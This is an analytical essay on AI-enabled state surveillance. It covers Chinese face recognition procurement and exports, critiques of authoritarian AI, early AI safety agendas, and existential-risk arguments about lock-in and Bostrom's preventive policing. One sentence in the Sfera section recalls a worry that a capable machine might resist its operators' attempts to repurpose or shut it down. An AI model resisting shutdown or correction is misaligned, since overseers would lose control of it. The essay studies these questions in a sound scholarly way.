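Its research on WeChat, the Chinese messaging app, is a less clear case. For *We Chat, They Watch* (2020), the researchers sent politically sensitive files between accounts registered outside China. WeChat then blocked the same files when accounts registered in China tried to send them. The company was evidently inspecting foreign users' files and using them to extend its Chinese blacklist. WeChat blocked the files by comparing their digital fingerprints with a list, which takes no machine learning. The lab had earlier found that WeChat also read the text inside images, which usually involves machine learning.

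Up to 2019, Citizen Lab published a lot about digital repression but little about AI. Two of its reports focused on governments' use of algorithms, both in Canada. *Bots at the Gate* (2018) examined automated decisions in the immigration and refugee system. *To Surveil and Predict* (2020) examined algorithmic policing, including software that the Vancouver police used to forecast break-ins.

### Does face recognition strengthen a government?

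In *AI-tocracy* (2023), Beraja, Kao and two other economists tried to measure this in China. They combined records of 9,267 local protests, demands and threats between 2014 and 2020 with nearly three million government procurement contracts. The records of unrest came from GDELT, a database of events extracted from news reports. They matched the contracts to a list of 7,837 Chinese face recognition companies and identified 28,023 purchases by police and other public security bodies.

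They first asked whether local governments buy more of this technology after unrest. In simplified form, their model is:

purchases next quarter = β × unrest this quarter + prefecture effect + quarter effect + controls

The prefecture effect removes permanent differences between prefectures, and the quarter effect removes changes that affect the whole country, so the regression compares each prefecture with itself in calmer and more troubled times. The estimate of β was about 0.20, meaning that when unrest rose by one standard deviation, purchases in the next quarter rose by about a fifth of a standard deviation. Purchases were only slightly higher just before unrest, which suggests officials were responding to the unrest.

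A booming city might still have both more protests and more money for cameras. The economists therefore used the weather, which can affect whether people protest but shouldn't otherwise affect what the police buy. An algorithm chose the best predictors of unrest from 18 weather measures and their combinations with unrest elsewhere in China on the same day. This raised the estimate to between 0.35 and 0.38. These higher estimates are somewhat fragile, because the method divides the data at random and the median over 100 different divisions was only 0.241. That median is still positive and close to the simpler estimate.

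It was harder to tell whether the purchases worked, because places with more unrest buy more surveillance, which would make the technology look less effective in a direct comparison. Beraja and colleagues therefore studied weather that tends to bring unrest. This weather brought less unrest in prefectures where the police had already accumulated more face recognition technology. Similar technology bought by bodies such as hospitals and schools had no such effect, so the result doesn't simply reflect richer or more modern places being calmer. Police forces that bought more of the technology also hired fewer people afterwards and shifted towards skilled desk jobs.

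This is much better evidence than a list of countries, but it has weaknesses. GDELT depends partly on Chinese media, which the state controls. The economists reply that censors have generally left local unrest alone and that their results are similar for more and less sensitive kinds of event. They also identify face recognition contracts by the company that won them, and their list of companies includes equipment makers such as Hikvision, so some of the contracts may have been for ordinary cameras. IPVM found the same confusion in the AIGS Index. The economists don't claim that China owes its stability mainly to AI.

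The companies benefited too. Within two years of winning its first police contract in a place with recent unrest, a company had produced about ten more software products than it otherwise would have, an increase of 48.6 percent. Some of this was commercial software with no government use. The company's chance of starting to export also tripled. One likely reason is that police contracts gave companies access to huge amounts of data, such as street camera footage, to train their software on. So a government that wants to suppress protest can end up with a stronger AI industry, which then has more to sell abroad.

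### Who buys it abroad

In *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2025) tracked these sales, starting with the 1,300 sources behind Feldstein's index. They confirmed that 313 of the sources described an international AI deal. The index also counted systems that governments bought at home, so the other sources were not necessarily wrong. The team then searched company websites and the news for more deals, including those of companies Feldstein had not covered, which brought the total to 1,636 between 2008 and 2021. China accounted for 250 of them and the United States for 215.

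Among the hundred largest economies, China sold AI to 83 countries and the United States to 57. To test whether China's lead simply reflected its large exports overall, the economists compared AI with other advanced technologies such as robotics and genomics. They subtracted the likelihood of a trade link in those technologies from the likelihood of one in AI, and the result was 47 percentage points higher for China than for other exporters. The comparison is a little awkward because the AI deals come from press releases and similar sources, while the figures for other technologies come from official trade statistics. The economists tried to limit this problem by looking mainly at whether two countries traded at all.

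Democracies still bought more surveillance AI overall. Strong democracies averaged 18.2 deals each and the rest 8.5, partly because the democracies are richer. But strong democracies bought fewer Chinese systems, averaging 1.6 against 2.2 for weak democracies and autocracies. After adjustment for wealth, distance and trade in other technologies, Chinese AI exports leaned towards the less democratic group by an estimated 22 percentage points, while American exports did not. This adjustment mostly resolves an apparent conflict with Feldstein, who compared raw percentages and found democracies ahead. Rich countries buy more technology of every kind, but weak democracies and autocracies buy more surveillance AI than expected from their other purchases.

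The timing of imports provides more evidence about governments' motives. In a year when unrest was one standard deviation higher than usual, a weak democracy or autocracy was 7.3 percentage points more likely to import Chinese surveillance AI. With a standard error of 4.1 points, that estimate is just short of significance at the 5 percent level. With controls for economic size, total trade and national trends, it rises to 9.7 points and is just significant. Strong democracies showed no such pattern. Imports of Chinese weapons also followed the pattern, but imports of American AI and of other advanced technologies from China did not.

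The study's most alarming findings have the weakest support. Of the 21 countries that imported an above-median amount of AI during periods of high unrest, one later became a consolidated democracy, compared with five of the 23 that imported less. With groups this small, the difference could easily be due to chance. Elections also became less free and fair in countries that bought Chinese AI during unrest, but Beraja and colleagues think it more likely that governments tightening political control both bought the AI and undermined elections than that the AI caused the decline. Elections also deteriorated when such governments bought American systems during unrest, though that estimate is less certain.

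### Chinese supply or local demand?

Some experts think China is deliberately exporting a model of authoritarian rule, and Feldstein found some support for this in 2019. Chinese companies often offered soft loans to countries such as Kenya, Laos and Uganda, which might not otherwise have been able to afford the equipment. Mauritius got long-term financing from the Chinese government on condition that it hired Chinese firms. Huawei gave the French town of Valenciennes a surveillance system as a showcase. The Wall Street Journal reported that Huawei technicians in Uganda and Zambia had personally helped officials spy on political opponents. The technicians mostly intercepted messages and tracked phones, but Uganda later agreed to buy a face recognition system from Huawei for $126 million.

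It's difficult to tell commercial ambition from state policy, because companies sell hard anyway. An official at Thailand's interior ministry told Feldstein that China had not offered any AI and that "Thais have to ask". Repressive governments also rarely relied on one supplier. Saudi Arabia bought safe-city systems from Huawei, face recognition cameras from the Japanese company NEC and mass surveillance equipment from the British arms maker BAE. By 2022 Feldstein was giving more weight to local reasons for buying. India, Pakistan, Iraq and Kenya all faced some combination of terrorism, insurgency and large refugee flows. A government might also buy because a rival had just done so.

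Beraja and colleagues tested a few of the supply explanations. Countries that received more Chinese aid were no more likely to import Chinese surveillance AI. Chinese investment in infrastructure didn't rise in years of unrest, so the AI purchases were not just a side effect of closer business ties. China's exports went disproportionately to less democratic countries even before American companies began announcing limits on such sales in 2018, so reduced American competition can't fully explain the pattern. Only three of the 23 American companies in the data, IBM, Microsoft and Google, had announced limits. The economists could not test whether the Chinese government was quietly subsidising exports to autocracies.

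The evidence suggests that Chinese supply and foreign demand both contributed. China's police gave its companies the data and money to become strong suppliers, and cheap credit widened the market. But foreign governments also seem to have had their own reasons for wanting the technology, because their purchases rise in the same year that they have unrest at home, which a plan made in Beijing would not easily explain.

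We can't tell much about the market today from this evidence, because the trade data end in 2021. Concern about exports has not faded. In October 2026, Dergacheva wrote in *How Authoritarian States Are Building an International Market for Digital Surveillance* that AI's main danger in authoritarian regimes is its ability to suppress any protest. That claim goes well beyond the Chinese prefecture data, which show that face recognition made unrest less likely, but not that it can prevent all protest.

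### Weaknesses of AI as a tool of repression

Several political scientists argued in 2026 that AI gives autocrats less control than people suppose. In *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026) note that any system that predicts who is dangerous needs a threshold. A low threshold catches more real opponents but also flags more harmless people, whose anger can create new opponents. A high threshold provokes less anger but misses real threats.

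Better engineering helps less than one might expect because real threats are rare. In a hypothetical city of one million people with 100 secret organisers, software that detects 90 percent of the organisers and wrongly flags 1 percent of everyone else would list about 10,000 people, of whom 90 would be organisers. The police would have to investigate everyone on the list or arrest people almost at random. Citizens also adapt, for instance by wearing masks or moving from public posts to private chats, and local officials manipulate the figures Beijing uses to judge them.

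Anastasopoulos and Lian expect governments to swing between the two kinds of error, tightening control at sensitive moments and then abruptly loosening it. Their example is the end of China's "zero covid" policy. In November 2022, after almost three years of strict controls, protesters across the country held up blank sheets of paper, and on 7 December the government announced a sweeping relaxation. This is a good example of a government backing down after pushing too hard, but it is weaker evidence about AI, because people were protesting against lockdowns, whether or not software had misjudged anyone.

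Xinjiang is a harder case for the argument. The authorities there accepted enormous numbers of false alarms and, in one week's count, sent most of the people IJOP flagged to camps. Setting a threshold for flagging people is a dilemma only if the government suffers for its mistakes, and a regime that can lock up a minority without much fear of the majority may not. The dilemma probably matters more when the surveillance covers people whose support the regime needs.

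Marginal Revolution's *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?* (2023) quotes a paper on the "Digital Dictator's Dilemma", which argues that people under heavy repression hide what they think. Their records therefore contain less useful information, and software trained on them performs worse. Such surveillance would work best where people still speak freely. This limits attempts to predict dissent from posts or messages, but matters less for cameras that only have to recognise faces.

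Even an accurate system needs people to act on what it finds. Lian (2026), in *Authoritarian AI's Last-Mile Problem*, points out that the people who enforce a regime's orders can shirk, defect or disobey. Feldstein observes that automated surveillance makes a ruler less dependent on the loyalty of human watchers, but the software replaces people who watch screens much more easily than people who make arrests. China's police hired fewer staff after buying face recognition, but they still had officers to send out.

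## What did AI safety research agendas say about surveillance?

By late 2019 anyone who followed the news could know about AI surveillance, but the safety field had written several of its best-known research agendas before then. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) announced an early one, the technical plan *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, in December 2014. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2016) covered a much wider range of topics. It drew on suggestions from the Puerto Rico conference of January 2015, was first published that year, and became the basis for an open letter that more than 8,000 people signed. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) addressed problems that researchers could already study in ordinary machine learning systems.

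The table shows where state surveillance comes up in each agenda. The entries for the 2015 and 2016 agendas are based on a hand count of five terms in the body text, excluding references: "surveillance", "facial recognition", "authoritarian", "Xinjiang" and "Uyghur". The entry for MIRI's agenda is based on its section headings. A hand count can be off by a word or so, and fixed search terms miss other wordings, such as "face recognition", which Amodei and colleagues use once, and "oppressors", which Russell and colleagues mention.

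| Agenda | Year | Authors | Stated scope | State surveillance | Form |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Agent Foundations* | 2014 | Soares and Fallenstein | Theory for aligning machines smarter than people | Not among the headings | None |
| *Research Priorities* | 2015 | Russell and colleagues | Making AI robust and beneficial, in the short and long term | "Surveillance" once, the other terms never | Part of one research question, on privacy |
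| *Concrete Problems* | 2016 | Amodei and colleagues | Accidents in machine learning systems | None of the five terms | None, though privacy and abuse appear as related work |

The three documents never mention "Xinjiang" or "Uyghur", but that means very little, because they date from 2014 to 2016 and detailed reporting on Xinjiang began only in 2017. They also can't represent everything the field published later. They do show that government surveillance had a small place on one of the three lists of problems before the facts about Xinjiang came out.

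### Theory for machines that did not exist

MIRI was concerned with machines smarter than people, which it thought might be decades away. So little was known about how such machines would be built that MIRI concentrated on basic concepts and theory that engineers might need later.

Soares and Fallenstein put most of the problems under "highly reliable agent designs". These include how a machine should model the world, make decisions, and reason about logical facts it hasn't yet worked out. They also include what the two call Vingean reflection, which is how a machine that improves itself can reason reliably about what it will become. The other headings cover error tolerance and value specification.

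None of these headings concerns an existing use of AI, so the list leaves out medical diagnosis and self-driving cars as well as surveillance. The absence of surveillance from a list like this is almost no evidence of what its authors knew or cared about. The agenda's original title, *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests*, made its scope clearer. According to a note added in July 2016 to MIRI's *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014), the institute changed the title to distinguish this agenda from a second one it planned to pursue in parallel.

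### One question about privacy

Russell and colleagues came closer to the subject. In a section on law and ethics, they ask how AI's ability to interpret data from surveillance cameras, phone lines and emails should interact with the right to privacy. They list this as a separate research question, alongside liability for self-driving cars, machine ethics, autonomous weapons and the responsibilities of computer scientists. They raised it about three years before Human Rights Watch described IJOP in English.

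But the question is very short and mentions no government or police force. The same item includes a question about how privacy risks will interact with cybersecurity and cyberwarfare. The reason it gives for protecting privacy is that society may otherwise not get the full benefit of combining AI with big data. That is a concern about losing public trust in a useful technology, and it has little to do with what a government might do to the people it watches.

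Russell and colleagues considered that oppressive governments might use AI, but in connection with weapons rather than surveillance. They asked whether autonomous weapons would become the tool of choice for oppressors or terrorists.

The agenda's layout, more than the wording of any one item, suggests that surveillance is a near-term problem. The short-term half has sections on economics, law and ethics, and computer science. The long-term half keeps only the four computer science headings (verification, validity, security and control), so it drops law and ethics, and privacy along with it. The agenda does not raise the possibility that surveillance could affect the far future, which would have interested someone worried about existential risk.

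The computer science headings fit state surveillance badly. Security means preventing manipulation by unauthorised parties, but the police in Xinjiang were authorised users of IJOP. Control means keeping meaningful human control over a system, and officials had that over IJOP, since they questioned the people it flagged and decided what to do with them.

Validity is more promising. A proof that a system is correct takes the form:

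if the environment satisfies assumptions φ, then the system's behaviour satisfies requirements ψ

Even if the proof is sound, the result can be bad because ψ was the wrong requirement. Russell and colleagues give the example of a robot vacuum cleaner that is required to clean up as much dirt as possible, so it repeatedly dumps out its dirt and cleans it up again. A rule that sends the police to anyone who uses an unusual amount of electricity could also be a wrong requirement, but someone has to judge that it is. The agenda's stated aim is that AI systems should "do what we want them to do", and by that standard the rule is not wrong if "we" are the Xinjiang police.

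Russell and colleagues say more than once that their lists are only examples, so a topic's absence from the long-term half doesn't mean they considered it and found it unimportant.

### Accidents only

Amodei and colleagues set the narrowest scope for work on present-day AI. They define an accident as unintended and harmful behaviour that may emerge from the poor design of an AI system, and all five of their research problems concern accidents. They say they strongly support work on privacy, security, fairness, economics and policy, but that their paper is about accidents.

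Near the end, "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" briefly lists other topics, including privacy and abuse. The entry on privacy is about applying machine learning to sensitive data such as medical records. The entry on abuse is about preventing people from using machine learning to attack or harm others, and its only reference is to an open letter about autonomous weapons. The paper mentions face recognition only once, in a footnote on how security differs from abuse. The footnote's example of a security problem is a criminal who tries to fool a legitimate face recognition system, so the threat comes from the person in front of the camera.

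Some of the five problems do occur in surveillance systems. Distributional shift, for example, means that a system learns from one kind of data and then has to work on another. Face recognition software trained on clear photographs and installed on a dusty street in Xinjiang would be a textbook case. If p₀ is the distribution of the training data and p* the distribution the system meets in use, one remedy is to give each training example x a weight:

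weight of x = p*(x) ÷ p₀(x)

The method gives more weight to photographs that resemble the street. It assumes that the relation between an image and its correct label stays the same, which nobody can test in advance, and its estimates become very unreliable if the two distributions are far apart. A better method would have helped to make medical software safer, but it could also have helped police cameras recognise more people without making those people safer.

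The agenda has less to offer on the harm that surveillance does when it works. Its section on side effects describes a robot that knocks over a vase while moving a box because nobody told it to avoid doing so. In Xinjiang, detaining people was an intended result of surveillance, not a side effect. One proposed remedy is more relevant because it would have the system understand everyone its actions affect and avoid harming their interests. A surveillance system built this way would have to take account of the people it watches, but a police force like Xinjiang's would have no reason to want one.

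"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" argues that more autonomous machines need more safety research, and says that systems that simply give a recommendation to a human user, such as speech systems, typically have relatively limited potential to cause harm. The remark about recommendations looks doubtful in light of what happened later. IJOP's main output was a kind of recommendation, a list of names, yet officials sent most of the people it flagged in one week of June 2017 to camps. A recommendation can do enormous harm if the people who receive it are under orders to act on it. The remark was about accidents and came before any of this was public, so it is hardly a sign of indifference. But it suggests how a focus on autonomous machines could lead researchers to underestimate the harm that simpler ones can do.

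*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* didn't cover everything its authors cared about. Two of the six, Dario Amodei and Jacob Steinhardt, also co-wrote *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2018 report on deliberate misuse, with 24 others. A police state's use of AI would fall much more naturally under misuse than under accidents.

### The governance side

Researchers in AI governance study how governments, companies and other institutions should handle AI, so their subject includes the behaviour of states. *AI Governance* (Dafoe, 2018) sets out an agenda for this work at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford. It is meant to introduce researchers to the field, and it lists the questions Dafoe thinks could be pivotal. Dafoe describes AI as a general purpose technology and reports that experts expect superhuman capabilities in strategic domains within decades.

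80,000 Hours' interview *Allan Dafoe on trying to prepare the world* shows that surveillance was among Dafoe's concerns. It lists extreme systemic risks that AI could create. Sensors everywhere, together with algorithms that recognise faces, could lead to "universal surveillance", and autonomous weapons could make it easier for authoritarian regimes to suppress their citizens violently. The list also includes mass unemployment and the discovery of the hidden submarines that countries rely on to retaliate after a nuclear attack. None of these risks requires a machine to escape human control.

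Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022), in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, describe a distinction that helps explain why governance researchers included surveillance in their work. Dafoe and Remco Zwetsloot had added a category of structural risk to the usual two, accidents and misuse. An accident happens when a fault or oversight makes a system behave harmfully, while misuse is deliberate. A structural risk arises when AI changes the wider environment in potentially disruptive or harmful ways, even if nobody uses it maliciously and nothing malfunctions.

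State surveillance can be classed as misuse, because of what the police do with it, or as a structural risk, because cheap monitoring changes the balance of power between a government and its citizens. It fits worst under accidents, the only category that *Concrete Problems* covers. This is only modest evidence that the gap lay mainly in the technical agendas, because the governance side of the comparison rests on one researcher and an interview. The comparison is also a little unfair to technical researchers, since nobody would expect a paper on distributional shift to discuss policing.

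### Surveillance as an existential risk factor

Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen tried to connect the harms of existing AI with existential risk. They criticised much of the writing on existential risk from AI for assuming machines with at least human-level general intelligence, and research on the harms of current systems for rarely, if ever, discussing existential threats.

They use the philosopher Toby Ord's definition of existential risk, which includes permanent dystopia as well as extinction. They also use his idea of a risk factor, something that makes a catastrophe more likely or leaves people less able to respond, though it may not be a catastrophe itself. The usual example is a war between great powers, which might push countries to develop or use worse weapons.

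Their argument about surveillance goes roughly as follows:

- AI surveillance greatly increases what governments know about their citizens and the power they have over them.
- It is spreading quickly to every kind of country, as Feldstein found in 2019.
- Laws and ethical rules are not keeping up, and even strong democracies often fail to protect people's rights.
- This makes a repressive autocracy like the one in George Orwell's *1984* more possible.
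- If such a regime emerged and became stable, it would be an existential catastrophe under Ord's definition.

The weak point in Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen's argument is that they don't explain what would make such a regime last. Many governments buy cameras, but that doesn't show that any of them could stay in power for centuries. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen also leave open how probable such a regime is. The best later evidence, from Chinese prefectures, shows that face recognition made unrest less likely, but it covers only seven years. Other writers on existential risk had more to say about how a totalitarian regime might endure.

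Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen then compare surveillance with other effects of AI, using a diagram with arrows from each effect to the existential risks it could increase. Tension between states affects five of their six sources of risk, for instance by encouraging an arms race or the use of nuclear weapons. Surveillance affects only one, a stable repressive regime. They tentatively conclude that AI's effect on relations between states and citizens is of less concern.

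Counting arrows is a crude way to rank risks, since one strong link could matter more than five weak ones. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen acknowledge this and call their conclusions highly uncertain. They also leave out some plausible arrows. For example, a government that watches everyone might find it easier to hide a dangerous weapons programme, because fewer insiders would dare to speak out. The ranking is still useful evidence about the field. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen had read Feldstein and wanted researchers to take present-day AI more seriously as a contributor to existential risk, yet they ranked surveillance below international rivalry.

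The works they cite for the surveillance link include Feldstein's survey, two annual reports by the AI Now Institute at New York University, and Kate Crawford's book *The Atlas of AI*. These come from AI ethics and foreign policy research. In 2022, safety researchers who wanted evidence about surveillance apparently still had to look outside their field.

### Six systems compared

In *From Democracies to Autocracies*, Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026) instead studied particular systems in detail. Their funding came from the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, through an AI governance programme at Oxford. They thank Darren Byler and Conor Healy, who had both documented the surveillance of Uyghurs, for their expertise.

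They chose six systems from countries with different kinds of government. Each had to show credible evidence of machine learning or other advanced statistics, and there had to be enough public information about it in English. They then compared the systems across ten stages, from the original idea through procurement and testing to the system's current state. At each stage they looked for features that support any of six authoritarian practices:

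- giving the executive more power to coerce people
- weakening oversight
- keeping safeguards that exist mostly on paper
- controlling information, including through invasive monitoring
- repressing people before they have done anything
- singling out particular groups for exclusion

| System | Country | Purpose | What the study reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| IJOP | China | Policing in Xinjiang | Advanced cameras supplied data, but simple rules determined detentions |
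| Sfera | Russia | Face recognition for fares on the Moscow metro | By 2022, 141 people identified through it had been detained over protests |
| Lavender | Israel | Identifying suspected militants in Gaza | Analysts reportedly spent 20 seconds checking a target |
| Flock Safety | United States | Number-plate cameras | Police gave vague reasons for searches, which made audits ineffective |
| Live facial recognition vans | United Kingdom | Finding suspects in public places | Operators had wide discretion and little regulation |
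| SlimmeCheck | Netherlands | Detecting welfare fraud in Amsterdam | It wrongly flagged non-Dutch applicants more often |

The Israeli military disputes the account of Lavender and says that analysts check whether each target meets the criteria in international law and in the military's own directives.

Sania and colleagues found that democracies and autocracies both merged data from many sources, reused administrative records for policing and left gaps in their laws. They had expected the features that enable repression to differ greatly between the two. They conclude that a country's type of government is not enough to identify where the danger is.

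That conclusion is weaker than it may sound, because the study looked for features that enable repression and left the features that restrain it for future work. It therefore considered a country's safeguards mainly where they failed. Six systems with such different purposes also can't rule out a pattern. *Researchers Detail How AI Systems Can Enable Authoritarianism* (Bernard, 2026) describes an apparent one, in which the examples of information control and preemptive repression come from China and Russia, while safeguards that existed only on paper were more of a problem in the United States and Israel.

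Amsterdam's SlimmeCheck shows that a democracy can build a bad system, but it is also the only one in this small sample of six that officials formally dismantled. The city tested it, disclosed the results and dropped it after finding that it performed worse than the existing method. Outside evaluators examined both SlimmeCheck and the British vans, but there is little public information about how anyone tested the other four. The authorities never disclosed pilot results for IJOP, which is still expanding.

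Russian officials presented Sfera as a convenient way to pay for metro rides. Police later used it against protesters, and many people who had attended earlier protests reported that police arrested them before large holidays, when no protest was planned. Sania and colleagues therefore advise developers to assume that governments will find new uses for a system and to design it to resist misuse. In an early research agenda, Russell and colleagues had worried about almost the opposite problem, that a capable machine would resist its operators' attempts to repurpose it or shut it down.

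Flock Safety is the least obvious example of state surveillance because businesses, homeowners' associations and private citizens buy the cameras and own the data, but police can search it. Its cameras are in more than 6,000 cities, according to Sania and colleagues, and informal sharing between camera owners and police has given federal agencies ways around state laws. In 2022, Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen described similar partnerships between Amazon's Ring doorbell business and more than 2,000 American police departments. In both cases, it is hard to say who is responsible when something goes wrong.

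Oddly, more technical detail is public about IJOP than about Flock. Sania and colleagues think such gaps in public information probably reflect real differences in oversight and accountability. But a simpler explanation for IJOP is that Human Rights Watch paid to have the police app reverse-engineered and somebody leaked classified documents.

Sania and colleagues call AI-enabled authoritarianism a current risk that depends neither on artificial general intelligence nor on especially capable models. Unlike Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, they don't argue that surveillance threatens humanity's long-term future. Many of their remedies are legal or administrative, such as limits on how long agencies can keep data and performance standards that systems must meet before trials. But they also want technical safeguards, because users can easily ignore procedures. Flock, for instance, has no way to detect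 when an authorised user abuses its database. Detecting such abuse is a practical problem for computer scientists, as concrete as preventing a robot from knocking over vases.

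## Where did writers on existential risk discuss surveillance?

A repressive regime threatens humanity's long-term future only if it lasts, and Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen did not explain what would make it last. Other writers on existential risk had been thinking about this for years. In October 2005 Bryan Caplan, an economist at George Mason University, posted highlights of a new essay on the subject to Econlib, an economics website. He and later writers discussed surveillance mostly as something a future government might do, and some of them thought humanity might need a great deal of it.

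### Why totalitarian regimes ended

Caplan's essay became the chapter "The totalitarian threat" in Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008). He asks whether the main totalitarian regimes were short-lived by nature or by accident. He defines a totalitarian regime as one that tries to remake human behaviour, using an official ideology, police terror, and control of the media, the army and the economy. Ordinary dictatorships, which demand less of people, have lasted much longer.

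Caplan thinks it was largely an accident that totalitarianism did not last in Germany, the Soviet Union and China. Hitler faced no serious opposition at home, and only military defeat removed the Nazis. Stalin and Mao ruled until they died, and their power was very secure even while they starved millions of people to death. Their systems softened only when new leaders were unwilling to keep sacrificing lives and wealth. Khrushchev released most of Stalin's slave labourers, Deng Xiaoping moved China towards a market economy, and Gorbachev lost control of his moderate reforms.

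These leaders lost faith partly because they could see that people in freer countries were richer and happier. A regime can prevent such comparisons by isolating itself, as North Korea has, but then it stops learning from the rest of the world. It may eventually fall so far behind that its neighbours can remove it at little risk to themselves. Caplan calls this the totalitarian dilemma and lists developments that could free a regime from it.

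| What weakened past regimes | What could remove the weakness |
|---|---|
| Leaders died | Drugs or treatments that greatly extend life |
| Secret sceptics rose to the top of the party | Brain scans, genetic screening or genetic engineering |
| Officials saw that freer countries did better | A world government, or a world of only a few totalitarian states |
| Stronger neighbours could invade | A world government |

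Caplan leaves better surveillance out of the table. He grants that something like the two-way television in George Orwell's *1984* would make it easier to root out dissent, but thinks it "unlikely to make totalitarianism last longer". He argues that the Soviet Union after Stalin kept its people in fear by jailing a few thousand dissidents a year, and that the real danger to the regime was officials with private doubts, which street cameras can't detect.

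This is an awkward point for anyone who argues that the spread of AI cameras leads to a permanent dictatorship. Feldstein's observation that automated surveillance makes a ruler less dependent on human watchers is a partial answer, since it concerns loyalty inside the regime. Software that reads an official's messages for decades might also be closer to a brain scan than to a camera, but it would still be bad at detecting someone who sounds loyal until he is promoted.

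Caplan also estimated the probability that a totalitarian world government will emerge within the next 1,000 years and then last for at least another 1,000. He first gave an estimate based on everything he knew, then others under various assumptions.

| Assumption | Probability |
|---|---|
| None | 5% |
| Cheap, accurate genetic screening for personality, with parents free to use it as they like | 3% |
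| The same screening, with extensive government regulation | 10% |
| The number of independent countries does not fall in 1,000 years | 0.1% |
| The number of countries falls to one | 25% |

Caplan admits that these are guesses, but they show which factors he considered important. His estimate varies by a factor of 250 depending on the number of countries, and by a factor of about three depending on the rules on genetic screening. The figures also imply that he thought the world had at most a 20 percent chance of becoming one country, because 20 percent of 25 percent is 5 percent, his overall estimate. He gave no separate figure for surveillance.

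### Lock-in

Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen took their definition of existential risk from Toby Ord, who describes an existential catastrophe in *The Precipice* (2020) as "getting locked into a bad set of futures". This covers extinction, a collapse from which civilisation never recovers, and a permanent dystopia, in which civilisation survives but in a terrible form with little or no value.

Ord divides dystopias by how many of the people living in them want them. The EA Forum, effective altruism's main discussion site, summarises his three types:

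- In an undesired dystopia, nobody wants the situation.
- In an enforced dystopia, some people want it and impose it on the rest.
- In a desired dystopia, most people want it.

Surveillance matters most for the enforced type. The forum's examples are Orwell's novel and, more tentatively, North Korea.

Anyone who accepted Ord's definition could no longer say that tyranny was a separate subject from existential risk. To leave surveillance out, they needed another reason, such as believing that permanent tyranny was very unlikely or that they could do little about it.

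*AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) examines how anyone could fix the future in place. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly a machine that can do any intellectual work a person can. The paper divides the problem into preserving information about what an institution is meant to do, carrying out those intentions, and preventing disruption. Its list of what made past institutions unstable includes foreign intervention, ageing and death, and social or technological changes that favour new values. The first two are also on Caplan's list.

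AI could solve Caplan's succession problem more directly than scanning the brains of future leaders. A regime could entrust its rules to software, which can be copied exactly and wouldn't age or change through exposure to other countries. This would work only if the software reliably did what its operators intended. Alignment researchers are trying to make that possible, so their success would remove one obstacle to a permanent dictatorship as well as one possible cause of human extinction.

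Finnveden and colleagues consider separately whether very stable institutions would be good, so lock-in does not necessarily mean dystopia in their work. A stable institution could protect people's rights or keep the peace.

Even people who recognised the danger had little research to rely on. The EA Forum's *Totalitarianism* entry, which cites sources from as late as 2022, lists ubiquitous surveillance, lie detection and autonomous weapons among the uses of AI that could entrench a totalitarian regime. It adds that AI could also conceivably destabilise such regimes, and that nobody had analysed in detail how AI might affect the risk. 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* refers readers to Caplan and Dafoe, and says it is unclear what work on the problem would look like.

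### The case for preventive policing

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, which the journal Global Policy published in November 2019, Bostrom considers whether humanity might need surveillance to survive.

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, or some shade of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and nobody can put a ball back. He asks what would have happened in the 1930s if anyone could have set off a nuclear explosion with a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. He thinks we were lucky that real nuclear weapons need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to make.

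His hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, some set of capabilities will eventually make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world economic output that lasts over a decade. The default condition has three features:

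- States cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing illegal things, even things that more than 99 percent of people strongly oppose.
- Countries have no reliable way to solve global problems that require them to cooperate.
- People and states have very varied motives, and a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. Bostrom calls these few the "apocalyptic residual".

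A technology could make these weaknesses disastrous in several ways. It could let individuals cause mass destruction, as in the glass-and-battery story, or tempt powerful states to strike first. It could reward millions of people for small actions that add up to a disaster, or cause an accident nobody foresaw. Surveillance mainly helps stop individuals from causing mass destruction. Bostrom thinks it could even make conflict between states worse, because the bloodiest wars depended on governments that were very good at taxing, conscripting and persuading their own people.

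He next looks for gentler ways to stop a destructive individual. Halting all research would be unrealistic, and in his view permanent stagnation would itself be an existential catastrophe. Slowing the most dangerous research is worthwhile, but if defence remains much harder than attack, it only delays the danger. Secrecy fails because other people make the same discovery, and deterrence doesn't work on people who don't mind being caught.

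Changing people's motives does less than one might expect. Bostrom estimates that halving the number of people who would use a black ball might reduce the risk by only 5 or 10 percent. His reason is that nobody knows how destructive the technology would be. It might take one such person to devastate civilisation or it might take thousands, and he treats each order of magnitude as about equally likely. The calculation is then roughly:

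share of risk removed by halving ≈ log₁₀ 2 ÷ orders of magnitude in the range

Since log₁₀ 2 is about 0.3, a range of three to six orders of magnitude gives Bostrom's answer.

That leaves policing good enough to catch nearly everyone before they act. Bostrom illustrates it with a "High-tech Panopticon", in which everybody wears a "freedom tag" (a deliberately Orwellian name) around the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in all directions. Software interprets the recordings as they arrive and, if it detects suspicious activity, passes the feed to a human "freedom officer", who can question the wearer or send the police or a drone. He calculates that at about $140 per person per year, the system could cover the whole world for less than 1 percent of world economic output.

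The last step in the argument is that governments might have to build such a system in advance and keep it on standby, because building it would take many years and the danger might appear within days, for example if a blogger explained how to turn a new laboratory result into a weapon. Bostrom acknowledges that this amounts to "turnkey totalitarianism", which is risky even if nobody intends to use it.

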